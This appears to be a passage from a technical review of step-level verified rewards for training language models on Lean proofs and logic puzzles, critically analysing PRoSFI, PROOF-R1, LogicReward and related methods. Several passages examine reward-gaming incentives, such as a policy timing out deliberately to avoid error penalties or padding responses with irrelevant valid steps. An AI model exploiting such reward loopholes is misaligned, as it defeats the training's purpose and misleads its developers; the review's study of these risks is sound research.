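Reinforcement learning with any reward would have produced part of the 2.5-point gain on miniF2F. Kim and Yun therefore trained STP-Lean with outcome rewards only, with tactic scores only, and with several altered versions of the combined method. The table shows the means and standard deviations of the results with 64 samples.

| Training of STP-Lean | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
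|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 56.7% ± 0.2 | 19.1% ± 0.4 |
| Outcome reward only | 57.9% ± 0.5 | 19.0% ± 0.3 |
| Tactic scores only | 56.8% ± 0.6 | 17.9% ± 0.8 |
| Both | 59.2% ± 0.5 | 19.0% ± 0.3 |
| Both, without the first-error rule | 58.2% ± 0.7 | 18.3% ± 0.3 |
| Both, without subtracting the success rate | 57.4% ± 0.7 | 18.3% ± 0.5 |
| Both, with −0.1 for every tactic of a failed proof | 58.7% ± 0.8 | 18.1% ± 0.6 |
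| Both, tactic advantage on all tokens | 57.8% ± 0.7 | 18.1% ± 0.8 |
| Both, tactic advantage on the last token | 57.5% ± 0.6 | 17.7% ± 0.5 |

Outcome rewards alone account for 1.2 of the 2.5 points. The tactic scores add the other 1.3, or about three problems out of 244. If the two results are independent, the standard deviation of their difference is about 0.7, so the 1.3-point gap is a little under two standard deviations. With 32 samples the gap is similar, at 1.4 points, but the spreads are wider. On ProofNet with 64 samples there is no gap.

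The spreads may also understate the uncertainty. Kim and Yun report results from each run's final checkpoint and do not describe repeating the training with different random seeds, though changing the seed alone can change the result. Their chosen version also has the highest miniF2F score in the table, and if they chose it partly for that reason, some of its lead is luck. However, the model again reached 59.2% on miniF2F when they increased the penalty from the first error onwards to −0.5, so the result does not depend on one lucky run.

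The most informative run gives −0.1 to every tactic of a failed proof. Kim and Yun include it to test whether valid and invalid tactics need different penalties, but it also removes every effect of the error's location, because a tactic's score depends only on whether Lean accepted the whole proof. The extra term amounts to more outcome reward, placed on the first token of each tactic. On miniF2F, this run scored 58.7% with 64 samples and 57.7% with 32, compared with 59.2% and 57.1% for the full method. These differences are well within the noise and point in opposite directions.

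On ProofNet, the full method scored about one point higher at both sample sizes. Kim and Yun take this as evidence that separate penalties are essential, but one point is only about two problems, because the test set contains about half of ProofNet's 371 problems. The evidence that Lean's error locations improved the policy is therefore weak, and much of the benefit on miniF2F may come from giving tactic names more weight in the update.

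Where the tactic advantage is placed seems to matter. The model did no better on miniF2F than with outcome rewards alone when the advantage was spread over all of a tactic's tokens or moved to the last one. A version that kept it on the first token and added the 10% of tokens the policy was least certain about scored 57.1%. Removing the first-error rule lowered scores slightly, by one point on miniF2F and 0.7 on ProofNet.

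Kim and Yun also tried crediting each tactic with the rewards of the tactics after it, much as the process-reward version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* does. The model scored 57.5% on miniF2F, and training was less stable. They also object that a faulty tactic could end up with a positive total reward if later tactics scored well.

### Valid steps that lead nowhere

One failed proof shows what the error log does not record. The first problem of the 2019 IMO is to find all functions f from whole numbers to whole numbers such that f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all a and b. The trained model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the equation, simplified the results and then called `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic on whole numbers. Lean reported an error at that call because the remaining goal was a statement about an unknown function, which `omega` cannot handle.

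Only `omega` and the tactics after it get the larger penalty. Lean accepts the nine substitutions because each is valid, but the plan had already gone wrong by the time the model wrote them. Kim and Yun acknowledge this limitation. Useless steps score even higher in an accepted proof, where every tactic gets 1. AlphaProof discourages such padding with a reward of −1 per tactic, but Kim and Yun's method has no equivalent.

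A reward for progress is difficult to define. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three additions to a plain success/failure reward while training a 7-billion-parameter prover that also reads Lean's feedback as it writes. All three applied only to successful proofs. With 32 samples, the prover trained with the plain reward solved 68.4% of miniF2F problems. Adding a reward based on the number of tactics gave 69.2%, one that favoured powerful automated tactics gave 68.0%, and one that measured the share of open goals each tactic closed gave 67.2%.

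That last measure comes closest to measuring progress, and it did worst. Its formula gives 0 to a tactic that splits one goal into two, the same score as a tactic that achieves nothing, even though splitting a goal into cases is often what makes a proof possible. The differences between the four results are too small to rank the rewards with confidence, but they don't suggest that scoring successful proofs more finely brings a large gain.

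### The effect of a time limit

Lean can take a long time to check a proof, so training needs a time limit. Kim and Yun stopped Lean after 15 seconds and counted any unfinished proof as a failure. They also tried limits of 5, 10 and 30 seconds. The 5-second limit did much worse than the others because even fairly simple proofs often exceeded it, so the policy received too few positive rewards. The 15-second limit gave the best overall balance, and the 10- and 15-second limits sometimes beat 30 seconds even though they reject more correct proofs.

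Kim and Yun's explanation is that a short time limit favours short proofs. Suppose two of four attempts are correct, one taking 3 seconds to check and the other 20. Under a 30-second limit, both pass and have an outcome advantage of +1. Under a 15-second limit, only the fast proof passes. Its advantage rises to +1.73 and the slow proof's falls to −0.58, so the update makes a correct proof less probable. Over many problems, the policy shifts towards proofs that Lean can check quickly. Kim and Yun hypothesise that these concise, standard proofs generalise better to new problems, but the experiment does not separate this from other effects of the limit.

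Lean may check a long proof of simple tactics quickly, while a single call to `nlinarith`, which searches for proofs of nonlinear inequalities, can run for a long time. A time limit therefore also discourages heavy automation. AlphaProof's reward has the opposite bias. It counts tactics rather than seconds, so it penalizes one slow tactic less than three fast ones.

A time limit in seconds also makes the verdict depend on the machine. A proof that needs 14 seconds on an idle machine may time out on a busy one, and the policy then receives a different reward for the same text. Lean has a built-in limit that counts memory allocations instead of seconds, so it depends much less on the machine's speed. The training prompt that Kim and Yun published turns this limit off.

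Kim and Yun's scoring gives a policy that cannot solve a problem a slight incentive to time out rather than make a mistake. Every tactic in a timed-out proof scores 0, while tactics in a proof with an error score −0.05 or −0.1. With a success rate of 0.25, a tactic in a timed-out proof has an advantage of −0.25, compared with −0.30 or −0.35 for one in a proof with an error. If the whole group fails, tactics in timed-out proofs have an advantage of 0, while the others have negative advantages. Kim and Yun report no sign that their models learned to time out deliberately, and average proof length stayed stable during training. Scoring timed-out tactics at −0.1 would remove the incentive.

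## PRoSFI and PROOF-R1: a solver checks each inference in logic problems

Kim and Yun could score individual tactics because their models already wrote Lean. A general-purpose model of the same size usually can't write Lean. Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and a version specialised for programming to reason about logic problems in English and then write Lean proofs. Few of the proofs compiled, and those that did relied heavily on generic tactics such as `simp`, which simplifies a goal automatically and bears little relation to the model's argument in English. Even after reinforcement learning, only 13.77% of responses to hard problems had both a right answer and Lean code that passed in full.

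In PRoSFI (Process Reward over Structured Formal Intermediates), published in March 2026, the model writes down only what it concludes at each step and from which premises. A prover then checks whether the conclusion follows.

### Premises in two languages

PRoSFI trains on ProverQA, which has 1,500 synthetic logic problems divided equally into easy, medium and hard. A language model supplies the problems' stories and wording, and the theorem prover Prover9 supplies their logic. Each problem contains facts, rules and some distractors, and the task is to classify a statement as true, false or uncertain.

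Every premise comes both in English and as a formula. One problem asks whether it is true that a woman called Hattie does not gain respect in her community. Three premises matter (the names in the formulas are shortened):

| Label | English | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | If Hattie stands up for her principles, she gains respect | stands_up(Hattie) → respect(Hattie) |
| h3 | Hattie has moral courage | courage(Hattie) |
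| h4 | Everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles | ∀x (courage(x) → stands_up(x)) |

The model reasons in English and then lists its steps in a structured format. Each step has an identifier, a list of dependencies (the premises or earlier steps it rests on), a conclusion written as a formula, and the name of a logical rule. After training, the model solved the Hattie problem in two steps:

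| Step | Dependencies | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | h3, h4 | stands_up(Hattie) |
| h_goal_false | h1, s1 | ¬¬respect(Hattie) |

The last step must match one of the answer options, in this case "false". Each step may have at most four dependencies, which keeps the inferences small. The prover checks each step as a separate problem, such as deriving stands_up(Hattie) from h3 and h4. Z3, Prover9 or a standard Lean tactic can easily solve problems of this size, so the model never has to write a proof.

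### One reward for the whole argument

PRoSFI gives each response one of four rewards:

- 1.0 if the answer is right and the prover verifies every step
- 0.3 if the answer is right but some step fails
- 0.1 if the format is correct but the answer is wrong
- 0 if the format is wrong

Suppose four responses in a group score 1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.367, so GRPO gives them advantages of about +1.63, −0.27, −0.27 and −1.09. The two middle responses have the right answer, but training makes them less probable. In the comparison run, where a right answer earned 1 regardless of the steps, the first three responses would each have scored 1 and had an advantage of about +0.58.

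The effect depends on the rest of the group. If no response passes every check and the rewards are 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, the two right answers each have an advantage of +0.96. A model that rarely writes a fully valid argument therefore learns mainly to get the answer right. Once some of its arguments pass, right answers with unverified steps start to fall below the group's average reward, and training shifts toward improving the reasoning.

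### Right answers and sound arguments

Chen and colleagues left out the "uncertain" problems, trained on 769 of the others and kept 64 for testing at each level of difficulty. They also generated 128 harder problems, the "extra" set. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, followed by soundness, the percentage of responses with both a correct answer and a valid argument.

| Training | Hard: right answers | Hard: soundness | Extra: right answers | Extra: soundness |
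|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the answer only | 91.31% | 21.97% | 86.96% | 11.87% |
| Full Lean proofs | 92.29% | 33.11% | 83.15% | 10.45% |
| PRoSFI | 92.97% | 76.07% | 91.94% | 56.10% |

Before training, the model answered 46.0% of the hard problems correctly, with a soundness of 9.0%. Rewarding only the answer doubled its accuracy, but about three quarters of the correct answers had faulty arguments. PRoSFI produced about the same accuracy with far better arguments.

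In one faulty argument from the answer-only run, the model inferred that a woman was not self-centred and then concluded that she was selfless. A reader could easily let that pass, but a solver treats `self_centred` and `selfless` as unrelated names and cannot infer anything about one from the other unless a premise connects them. In another case, the model established that a man was facing adversity and was either staying motivated or pursuing goals. It then concluded that he overcame the challenge, which is a reasonable guess that no premise supports.

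The soundness figures come from another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, which checked the reasoning for errors. Chen and colleagues used a judge because the formal steps may not cover everything in the English text, so a response can pass the prover and still contain a bad argument. They checked 20 of the judge's verdicts by hand. All ten on the answer-only model were correct. Of the ten on PRoSFI, two were too strict: one faulted a response for citing an unnecessary premise, and the other faulted a response for naming the wrong rule.

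Twenty verdicts is a small sample, but occasional misjudgements could hardly explain the gap between 22% and 76%. A more serious concern is that the two runs may have presented the problems differently. The published prompt for the answer-only run gives the premises only in English, while PRoSFI's prompt numbers them and adds the formulas. The main text, however, says the answer-only run also included formal premises. If that run used the published prompt, some of the improvement may come from the clearer presentation of the problem.

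PRoSFI also improved soundness on Knights and Knaves, a set of puzzles about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie. Training used puzzles with three to seven islanders. On puzzles with eight, PRoSFI reached 80.94% soundness and 97.38% accuracy, compared with 47.94% and 94.25% for answer-only training.

### PROOF-R1 and the store of accepted conclusions

PRoSFI gives a response the same score of 0.3 whether one step is bad or every step is. PROOF-R1 (Zhang et al., September 2026) uses almost the same step format but scores each step separately and restricts what a later step may build on.

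Their example about Alex, who is an engineer but not a manager, shows how the restriction works if a fifth premise is added:

- p1. If Alex is a manager, Alex has access.
- p2. Alex is not a manager.
- p3. If Alex is an engineer, Alex has access.
- p4. Alex is an engineer.
- p5. If Alex lacks access, Alex needs an escort.

Suppose the policy writes three steps, which the verifier puts through the solver test in order.

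| Step | Cites | Conclusion | What the solver tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | p1, p2 | Alex lacks access | p1, p2 and "Alex has access" | Satisfiable, so s1 fails |
| s2 | s1, p5 | Alex needs an escort | Nothing, because s1 is not in the store | s2 fails |
| s3 | p3, p4 | Alex has access | p3, p4 and "Alex lacks access" | Unsatisfiable, so s3 passes |

Step s1 is the faulty argument discussed earlier, and Z3 refutes it with the same counterexample. Step s2 would follow if s1 were true, but it fails because a step may cite only the original premises and conclusions the verifier has accepted and stored. The verifier stores the conclusion of s3, so later steps can cite it.

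The solver receives only the formulas that a step cites. If s3 had cited only p3, Z3 could have set "engineer" to false and the step would have failed, even though p4 was in the problem. The policy therefore has to learn to cite every formula an inference depends on.

Zhang and colleagues prove by induction that if every step behind an answer passes, the premises entail the answer. The first step uses only premises, so its conclusion follows from them. Each later step uses only premises and conclusions that already follow from them, so its conclusion follows too. The proof assumes that the formulas represent the English faithfully, that the premises don't contradict each other and that the software works correctly.

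### Rules, progress and step scores

A valid step must also name the rule it uses. The training prompt lists eight logical rules and a ninth that ties the final step to an answer option. Step s3 uses implication elimination, which infers B from "if A then B" and A. If the policy had labelled s3 "modus tollens", which infers "not A" from "if A then B" and "not B", the step would have passed the solver test but failed the rule check.

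The verifier keeps a second store of conclusions that pass both tests. In the rule check, a step can cite only premises and conclusions from this store. A mislabelled step can therefore support later steps in the solver test, but every later step that depends on it fails the rule check.

A separate progress check lowers the reward for a step whose conclusion repeats an earlier one, restates a cited formula or is true in every possible case. Such a step is valid, so its conclusion can still enter both stores. Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, use a stricter test in their system, SPRING. A step earns a novelty reward only if the steps already accepted, together with the puzzle's general constraints, do not imply it. If the policy has derived A and then B, joining them as "A and B" can earn full marks in PROOF-R1 but no novelty reward in SPRING.

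The four verdicts give each step a score:

| Score | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 0 | The step is malformed |
| 0.1 | The step is well formed but fails the solver test |
| 0.3 | The step passes the solver test but fails the rule or progress check |
| 1 | The step passes everything |

To turn the score into an advantage, the trainer needs a baseline. GRPO compares whole responses to the same problem, but the third step of one response may have nothing in common with the third step of another. Zhang and colleagues instead compare a step with recent steps that used the same rule, because some rules are harder to apply correctly than others. Each rule has a running average that starts at 0.5, and after every batch the new average is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the batch's mean score. After 100 training steps, these averages predicted step scores with an error of 0.18, compared with 0.24 for a single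 average over all rules.

The trainer also keeps the baseline between 0.3 and 0.7, so a fully verified step always has a positive advantage, between +0.3 and +0.7, and a step that fails the solver test always has a negative one. This corrects a weakness in Kim and Yun's method, which gives valid tactics negative advantages whenever the whole proof fails. Limiting the baseline also preserves a training signal when every response in a group reaches the same answer.

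### Credit for the steps behind the answer

A response can contain valid steps that its answer doesn't depend on. PROOF-R1 finds the steps the answer does depend on by starting from the final step and collecting the steps it cites, then the steps those cite, and so on back to the premises. If the policy's final step cited s3 to conclude that Alex has access, the trace would include s3 and the final step but not s1 or s2.

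The answer earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the trainer converts this into an advantage within the group, as GRPO does. Only the steps in the trace receive it. The total for an ordinary step is

step advantage = 3 × (step score − baseline for its rule) + outcome advantage, if the step supports the answer

The trainer spreads this total evenly over the tokens of the step, so a long step has no more weight than a short one.

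Suppose two of eight responses are right, which gives right responses an outcome advantage of +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. With a baseline of 0.6, the totals are:

| Step | In a right response | In a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Score 1, supports the answer | +2.93 | +0.62 |
| Score 1, not used | +1.20 | +1.20 |
| Score 0.1, supports the answer | +0.23 | −2.08 |
| Score 0.1, not used | −1.50 | −1.50 |

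Valid steps can gain credit even in a wrong response, which is not possible with plain GRPO or PRoSFI. But a step that fails the solver test can also receive slightly positive credit if a correct answer depends on it. The trace follows the dependencies the policy declared, whether or not the steps passed, so the credit for a lucky answer to a hard problem can outweigh the penalty for bad reasoning. If half the responses had been right, the outcome advantage would have been +1 and the same faulty step would have received −0.50. Zhang and colleagues apply further controls to the credits before the update, so the actual totals may differ.

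In the table, every valid but unused step earns +1.20, so a policy could collect reward by padding its responses with correct but irrelevant deductions. There is little sign that this happened. With Qwen2.5-7B, responses averaged 355 tokens after training, almost exactly as many as before, compared with 836 after training with plain GRPO.

### When the checking happens

In Zhang and colleagues' implementation, the model receives a single prompt and writes its reasoning, all its steps and its answer in one response. The verifier checks the steps only after the response is finished, so a failed step doesn't interrupt generation, and the response format has no place for a verdict. Zhang and colleagues describe verification as defining the process by which the model constructs a proof, but these details suggest that the solver doesn't steer the model as it writes.

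In one case study, the premises say that a man called Jayceon has no raw talent, and that he either has raw talent or is dedicated, but not both. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B concludes that he is not dedicated, although the premises imply that he is, and then uses this conclusion to reach a wrong answer. The verifier rejects both steps, but only after the model has written them.

The store therefore limits what the verifier counts as proved when it grades a response, but not what the model can write. Unlike AlphaProof's search, the model can continue from any mistake, and training only makes this less likely. At test time the model works without the solver, and an answer counts as correct even if none of its steps would pass the solver's check.

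Checking afterwards is cheap. With Qwen2.5-7B, 100 training steps took 2.73 hours, compared with 2.64 for GRPO without step checks.

### Results for a weak and a strong model

Zhang and colleagues' two main models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the newer Qwen3-8B, which has a built-in thinking mode. They tested both on 681 ProverQA problems. Besides accuracy, they report the percentage of steps that pass the solver test and the percentage that pass the rule check. Both rates count individual steps, so they don't directly measure how many complete proofs are valid.

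The weaker model reached 62.8% accuracy with PROOF-R1, 3.2 points above the best competing method. Training raised its share of rule-verified steps from 18.91% to 41.19%, but the share that passed the solver test rose only from 67.64% to 70.17%. The model improved much more at naming its rules and building on properly labelled steps than at drawing valid conclusions.

On the hard problems, its accuracy was 44.89%, and only 19.38% of its steps passed the rule check, which is the standard the method was designed to teach. The share of logical inferences was higher than 19.38%, since 58.74% passed the solver test and one wrong label can make a whole chain fail the rule check.

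Qwen3-8B did far better. Over all difficulties, 96.56% of its steps passed the solver test and 94.36% passed the rule check, compared with 95.13% and 89.28% for the best competing methods. Accuracy was already close to its ceiling, so training could raise it only a little. Two systems without extra training, LogicAgent and Graph of Verification, were slightly more accurate with this model. Both call the model several times for each problem, and they generated about 12,600 and 9,100 tokens per response, compared with about 1,200 for PROOF-R1.

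Zhang and colleagues also tested two other models. GLM-Z1-9B, which has a thinking mode, improved from 71.76% to 89.33% in accuracy and from 52.47% to 87.26% in rule-verified steps. Llama-3.1-8B, which does not, improved from 46.30% to 53.95% in accuracy and from 9.20% to 23.02% in rule-verified steps. The weaker model again had far more trouble passing the rule check.

PROOF-R1 beat PRoSFI under light training, but nobody has compared them at the scale where PRoSFI did well. Chen and colleagues had not released their code for PRoSFI, so Zhang and colleagues wrote their own version. That version scored 38.61% on the hard problems with Qwen2.5-7B, whereas Chen and colleagues report 92.97% with the same base model. The test problems differ, and so does the amount of training. Chen and colleagues ran 960 iterations with batches of 64, while Zhang and colleagues ran 1,098 steps with batches of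 8 and trained only a small set of added parameters.

Unlike PRoSFI's soundness figures, the verification rates don't depend on a language model's judgement. Zhang and colleagues rechecked 31,588 steps from Qwen2.5-7B with two other solvers, cvc5 and veriT, and with the proof assistant Isabelle. Some queries went unresolved, but no tool contradicted a verdict from Z3. GPT-5.5 also judged a sample of 2,000 steps without access to Z3's verdicts. It agreed with Z3 on 1,952 of the 1,957 steps that Z3 had settled.

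These checks show that the solver applied logic correctly to the formulas it received, but they don't cover the free-form reasoning that comes before the formal steps. Qwen3-8B could reach its answer by a bad argument in its thinking mode and then write a valid proof of the same answer, and PROOF-R1 would give the proof full marks. Chen and colleagues' judge, despite its faults, did assess the English text. The verification rates are also close to the reward used in training, so they measure how well the model learned the task it was trained on.

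### What each part contributes

To separate the two main parts of PROOF-R1, Zhang and colleagues trained versions without the step verification and without the tracing back from the answer. These are the results on the hard problems:

| Model | Version | Accuracy | Pass solver test | Pass rule check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full method | 44.89% | 58.74% | 19.38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Without step verification | 37.86% | 40.16% | 11.65% |
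| Qwen2.5-7B | Without tracing | 41.37% | 44.18% | 16.69% |
| Qwen3-8B | Full method | 92.63% | 93.55% | 90.22% |
| Qwen3-8B | Without step verification | 90.28% | 82.52% | 57.73% |
| Qwen3-8B | Without tracing | 89.61% | 93.55% | 85.71% |

Step verification has the clearest effect. Removing it lowers Qwen3-8B's accuracy by only 2.4 points but its score on the rule check by 32.5 points. Removing tracing lowers the model's accuracy more, by 3.0 points, but leaves the solver rate unchanged.

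With Qwen2.5-7B, removing the tracing also lowers the solver rate by 14.6 points, which is surprising because tracing does not check whether steps are valid. One possible explanation is that without tracing, every step in a correct response gets credit for the answer, including invalid steps that the answer did not depend on, and a weak model writes many of these.

No version removes only the store, so the experiments support scoring steps with a solver but don't show how much it helps to stop later steps from citing rejected conclusions. A useful test would score steps in the same way but let later steps cite those conclusions, as an ordinary step-by-step check could.

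*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that rewards have to apply to the text that earned them. The model writes separate arguments that a statement is true, that it is false and that the premises leave it open, and Lean checks the proofs in the first two. Each argument gets a reward that applies only to its own text. With Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on six sets of problems was 93.67%. It fell to 90.76% when the same rewards applied to the whole response and to 86.86% when they applied to random stretches of text. Plain GRPO, which has no step rewards, scored 92.70%, higher than both versions with misplaced rewards.

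### Other collections of problems

Zhang and colleagues also tested the ProverQA-trained models, without further training, on FOLIO, a collection of problems written by people, and ProofWriter, a synthetic collection. Each cell gives the figures before and after training with PROOF-R1.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Pass solver test | Pass rule check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | Qwen2.5-7B | 49.67 → 62.75% | 68.97 → 69.30% | 15.04 → 28.47% |
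| FOLIO | Qwen3-8B | 88.89 → 90.85% | 64.46 → 82.58% | 38.87 → 59.70% |
| ProofWriter | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.67 → 67.33% | 66.42 → 72.96% | 15.55 → 31.27% |
| ProofWriter | Qwen3-8B | 80.89 → 94.89% | 77.07 → 97.57% | 51.78 → 85.46% |

FOLIO problems need rules for "all" and "some" that are absent from the ProverQA training data, such as inferring that something is red from the fact that a particular ball is red. Zhang and colleagues added seven families of these rules to the prompt and the checker. After training, 86.21% of Qwen3-8B's steps that used these rules passed the solver test, up from 63.24% before. Training on ProverQA evidently helped the model write checkable steps even with unfamiliar rules.

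The accuracy gain for Qwen3-8B on FOLIO is much less certain. The test had 51 problems with three responses each, so a difference of two percentage points is about three responses. The weaker model shows the same pattern as on ProverQA, with large gains in rule-verified steps and small gains in valid inferences.

### Answers that no proof can establish

PRoSFI's training left out the problems whose answer is "uncertain", and PROOF-R1's formal set-up assumes that the premises entail the correct answer. A list of valid steps can prove a statement true or false, but it can't show that the premises leave the question open, because that is a claim about every possible proof. A solver can show this by finding one case in which the premises and the statement are all true and another in which the premises are true and the statement is false, though neither case is a step in the model's written argument.

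*Logic-Verified GRPO* reports that scoring steps can nevertheless help with such problems. Z3 checks each step independently, and the response earns credit in proportion to its valid steps. The paper trains Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model less than half the size of PRoSFI's, and tests it on FOLIO and another collection, ProntoQA. Both this reward and an answer-only reward raised overall accuracy by 8 to 10 points. On statements that the premises neither prove nor disprove, however, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 55.6% with step checking and fell to 38.9% with the answer-only reward.

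The paper's explanation is that graded feedback teaches the model the difference between finding a valid proof and finding none. This is plausible because a model that no longer gets credit for invented steps has fewer ways to reach an unsupported yes or no. But the evidence is limited. All three percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 36, so the test may have included as few as 36 such statements, and the gain would then be five statements.

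*Rubric as Reward* describes a related experiment with the same 3-billion-parameter model. Its reward has five separately weighted parts. A program can verify the answer, the format and, with Z3, the validity of the steps. The other two parts, good use of the premises and completeness of the reasoning, require judgement. The best version answered 51.8% of 166 hard problems correctly, 6.6 percentage points more than the untrained model. But training tended to improve the parts that a program could verify at the expense of those that needed judgement.

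### What the formal premises leave out

In all of PROOF-R1's experiments, the prompt gives each premise and answer option as a formula beside the English sentence. The model has to write its own conclusions as formulas, but it can copy the names and notation. It never has to determine whether "either skilled in mathematics or artistic" allows both, or whether "stands up for her principles" in one sentence means the same as "acts on her beliefs" in another. The verifier also uses the supplied formulas, so a misreading of the English premises cannot enter the proof. With ordinary text, a person or program must first translate the sentences into formulas, which is usually the hardest part of checking the text.

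The VeriLogic experiments show how much formal premises can help. When Chen and colleagues supplied the problems in Lean's notation, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B rose from 80.70% to 90.00% before any training. Reinforcement learning with a reward for right answers added another 2.70 points, but training with random rewards added 1.94, so the content of the reward accounts for only 0.76 points of the gain. These problems may have been easier than most to formalize, because language models wrote the formal versions and the researchers kept only those that passed Lean's checks.

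SPRING comes closer to working from ordinary text because the model translates the clues itself. Z3 first checks that the translated clues are consistent and lead to a single answer, then uses them to check the steps. Ali and colleagues found that this improved accuracy over the best answer-only training by up to 15.43 points on ZebraLogic, a set of grid puzzles, and by up to 11.39 points on logic questions from the US law school admission test.

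A mistranslated clue can still pass the first check. If the model translates "Anna lives to the left of Ben" with "right" instead of "left", the resulting puzzle may still have one solution, and every deduction from it may be valid. The reward for the final answer will usually expose the mistake, because the answer key belongs to the original puzzle, but the solver will have approved each step towards the wrong answer. Grid puzzles are also simple to translate, because each clue relates items from a fixed list of people, houses and attributes.

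## LogicReward: checking steps written in everyday language

PRoSFI and PROOF-R1 receive every premise as a formula, whereas *LogicReward* (Xu, Fei and colleagues, 2025) starts from ordinary text. A language model translates the text into formulas, and the proof assistant Isabelle checks the reasoning.

The problems come from eight datasets. Some, such as ProofWriter and FOLIO, contain logic puzzles. Others are closer to everyday reasoning. QASC has science questions, LogiQA has questions from Chinese civil-service exams, and e-SNLI has pairs of sentences to be labeled by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

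The model answers in numbered steps, each with one line for the premises, one for any unstated assumption and one for the conclusion. In the prompt's example, the premises are that Harry read a book and that people who read books will be smart, and the conclusion is that Harry will be smart. The unstated assumption is that Harry is a person, which readers take for granted but a prover needs in order to derive the conclusion.

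### How a step gets its score

Half of the score depends on whether the cited premises come from the problem. Software converts each sentence into a list of numbers and computes the cosine similarity between each cited premise and each premise given in the problem. The similarity is close to 1 when two sentences have similar meanings.

premise validity = average, over the cited sentences, of the highest similarity to any given premise

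This test is loose because sentences with opposite meanings, such as "Tom is a dad" and "Tom is not a dad", often get high similarity scores when they share a subject and most of their words. The formula also compares citations only with the original premises, so a step that correctly builds on an earlier conclusion can score lower. It leaves out the assumption line.

The other half is logic validity. A language model translates the step into Isabelle's language, describing actions as events. "Harry read a book" becomes the claim that there is an event, that it is an act of reading, that Harry performs it and that a book is what he reads. The step then gets

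- 1 if Isabelle can parse the translation and verifies the inference
- 0 if Isabelle can parse the translation but the inference fails
- the average probability that the model gave to the tokens of the inference, if Isabelle can't parse the translation

The two halves combine as follows:

step validity = (premise validity + logic validity) / 2

total score = 0.5 × average step validity + 0.5 × answer score

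The answer score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The formula Xu and colleagues print halves the total once more, which would cap it at 0.5, but their reported scores go up to 1. The extra halving does not change the ranking of responses.

### Linking "dad" and "father"

Xu and colleagues use the words "dad" and "father" to explain why a prover needs help with ordinary language. Suppose a problem says that Tom is a dad and that every father has a child, and the model concludes that Tom has a child. A simplified translation, without events, is

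1. Dad(Tom)
2. ∀x (Father(x) → HasChild(x))
3. Therefore HasChild(Tom)

Isabelle can't derive line 3 because `Dad` and `Father` are unrelated names. Tom could be a `Dad` without being a `Father`, and then line 2 wouldn't apply to him. If the model copied both premises exactly, the step has a premise validity of 1 and a logic validity of 0, so the step scores 0.5.

Now the model adds the assumption ∀x (Dad(x) → Father(x)). With lines 1 and 2, this implies that Tom is a `Father` and therefore has a child, so the logic validity rises to 1 and the step scores 1. If this is the only step and the answer is right, the total rises from 0.75 to 1. Xu and colleagues call adding such assumptions soft unification.

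### Scores that select training data

Xu and colleagues collected eight responses to each of about 6,000 problems, five from Qwen3-8B and three from GPT-4o. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B in two stages. Each model first learns to imitate the highest-scoring response to each problem through supervised fine-tuning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring responses and trains the model to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one, compared with a frozen copy of the model.

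Isabelle therefore filters the data before training starts, and the trainer never calls it during the updates.

Storing the scores saves a lot of time. Every step needs a translation by a language model and a proof check, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge would slow down reinforcement learning on fresh rollouts. Instead, they check each of roughly 48,000 responses once, apart from later revisions, and can reuse the results in several training runs.

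Like any fixed filter, this one doesn't check the trained model's own outputs for mistakes. Llama in particular learns entirely from the responses of two other models. The selection is also relative, so if all eight responses to a problem are bad, the least bad one still becomes an example to imitate. However, the model can't discover flaws in the scoring by trial and error, because its own outputs aren't scored.

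### Results on eight benchmarks

The test questions come from the same eight collections as the training problems, with up to 300 from each. The table shows accuracy in percent. The learned reward is Nemotron-70B-Reward, a model that scored each step in place of Isabelle.

| Test | Llama, untrained | Llama, learned reward | Llama, LogicReward | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, LogicReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
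| Multi-LogiEval | 73.7 | 66.7 | 79.0 | 82.5 | 89.7 |
| ProofWriter | 48.0 | 59.1 | 48.4 | 94.5 | 97.0 |
| FOLIO | 54.7 | 52.4 | 57.1 | 62.8 | 89.0 |
| ProntoQA | 86.0 | 90.6 | 90.3 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| ProverQA | 47.7 | 62.1 | 60.1 | 87.2 | 92.1 |
| LogiQA | 50.5 | 54.3 | 56.0 | 67.9 | 63.2 |
| e-SNLI | 47.3 | 56.4 | 62.1 | 63.5 | 65.3 |
| QASC | 81.2 | 97.0 | 97.8 | 91.3 | 99.6 |
| Average as published | 60.4 | 66.0 | 71.4 | 82.3 | 85.5 |
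| Plain mean of the rows | 61.1 | 67.3 | 68.9 | 81.2 | 86.9 |

The published averages don't match the plain means, and Xu and colleagues describe no weighting that would explain the difference. With plain means, Llama's gain falls from 11.0 points to 7.7, while Qwen's rises from 3.2 to 5.7. LogicReward's lead over the learned reward falls from 5.4 points to about 1.5, and it comes from five of the eight tests.

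Two other rewards did worse. Llama's published average was 64.3% when the reward was the model's confidence in its own tokens, and 60.2% when GPT-4o picked the best and worst responses. However, these rewards seem to have had fewer responses to select from. LogicReward could also use responses that a language model had revised with Isabelle's help, while the description of the other rewards mentions only the original responses. Some of LogicReward's lead may therefore come from the revisions rather than better scoring.

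More than half of Qwen's total gain comes from FOLIO, where its accuracy rose by 26.2 points. The same model started at nearly 89% in the PROOF-R1 experiments, where the prompt included formulas, so its low starting accuracy here may be partly due to the lack of formulas. On LogiQA, Qwen's accuracy fell by 4.7 points, or about 14 of 300 questions, which could be chance.

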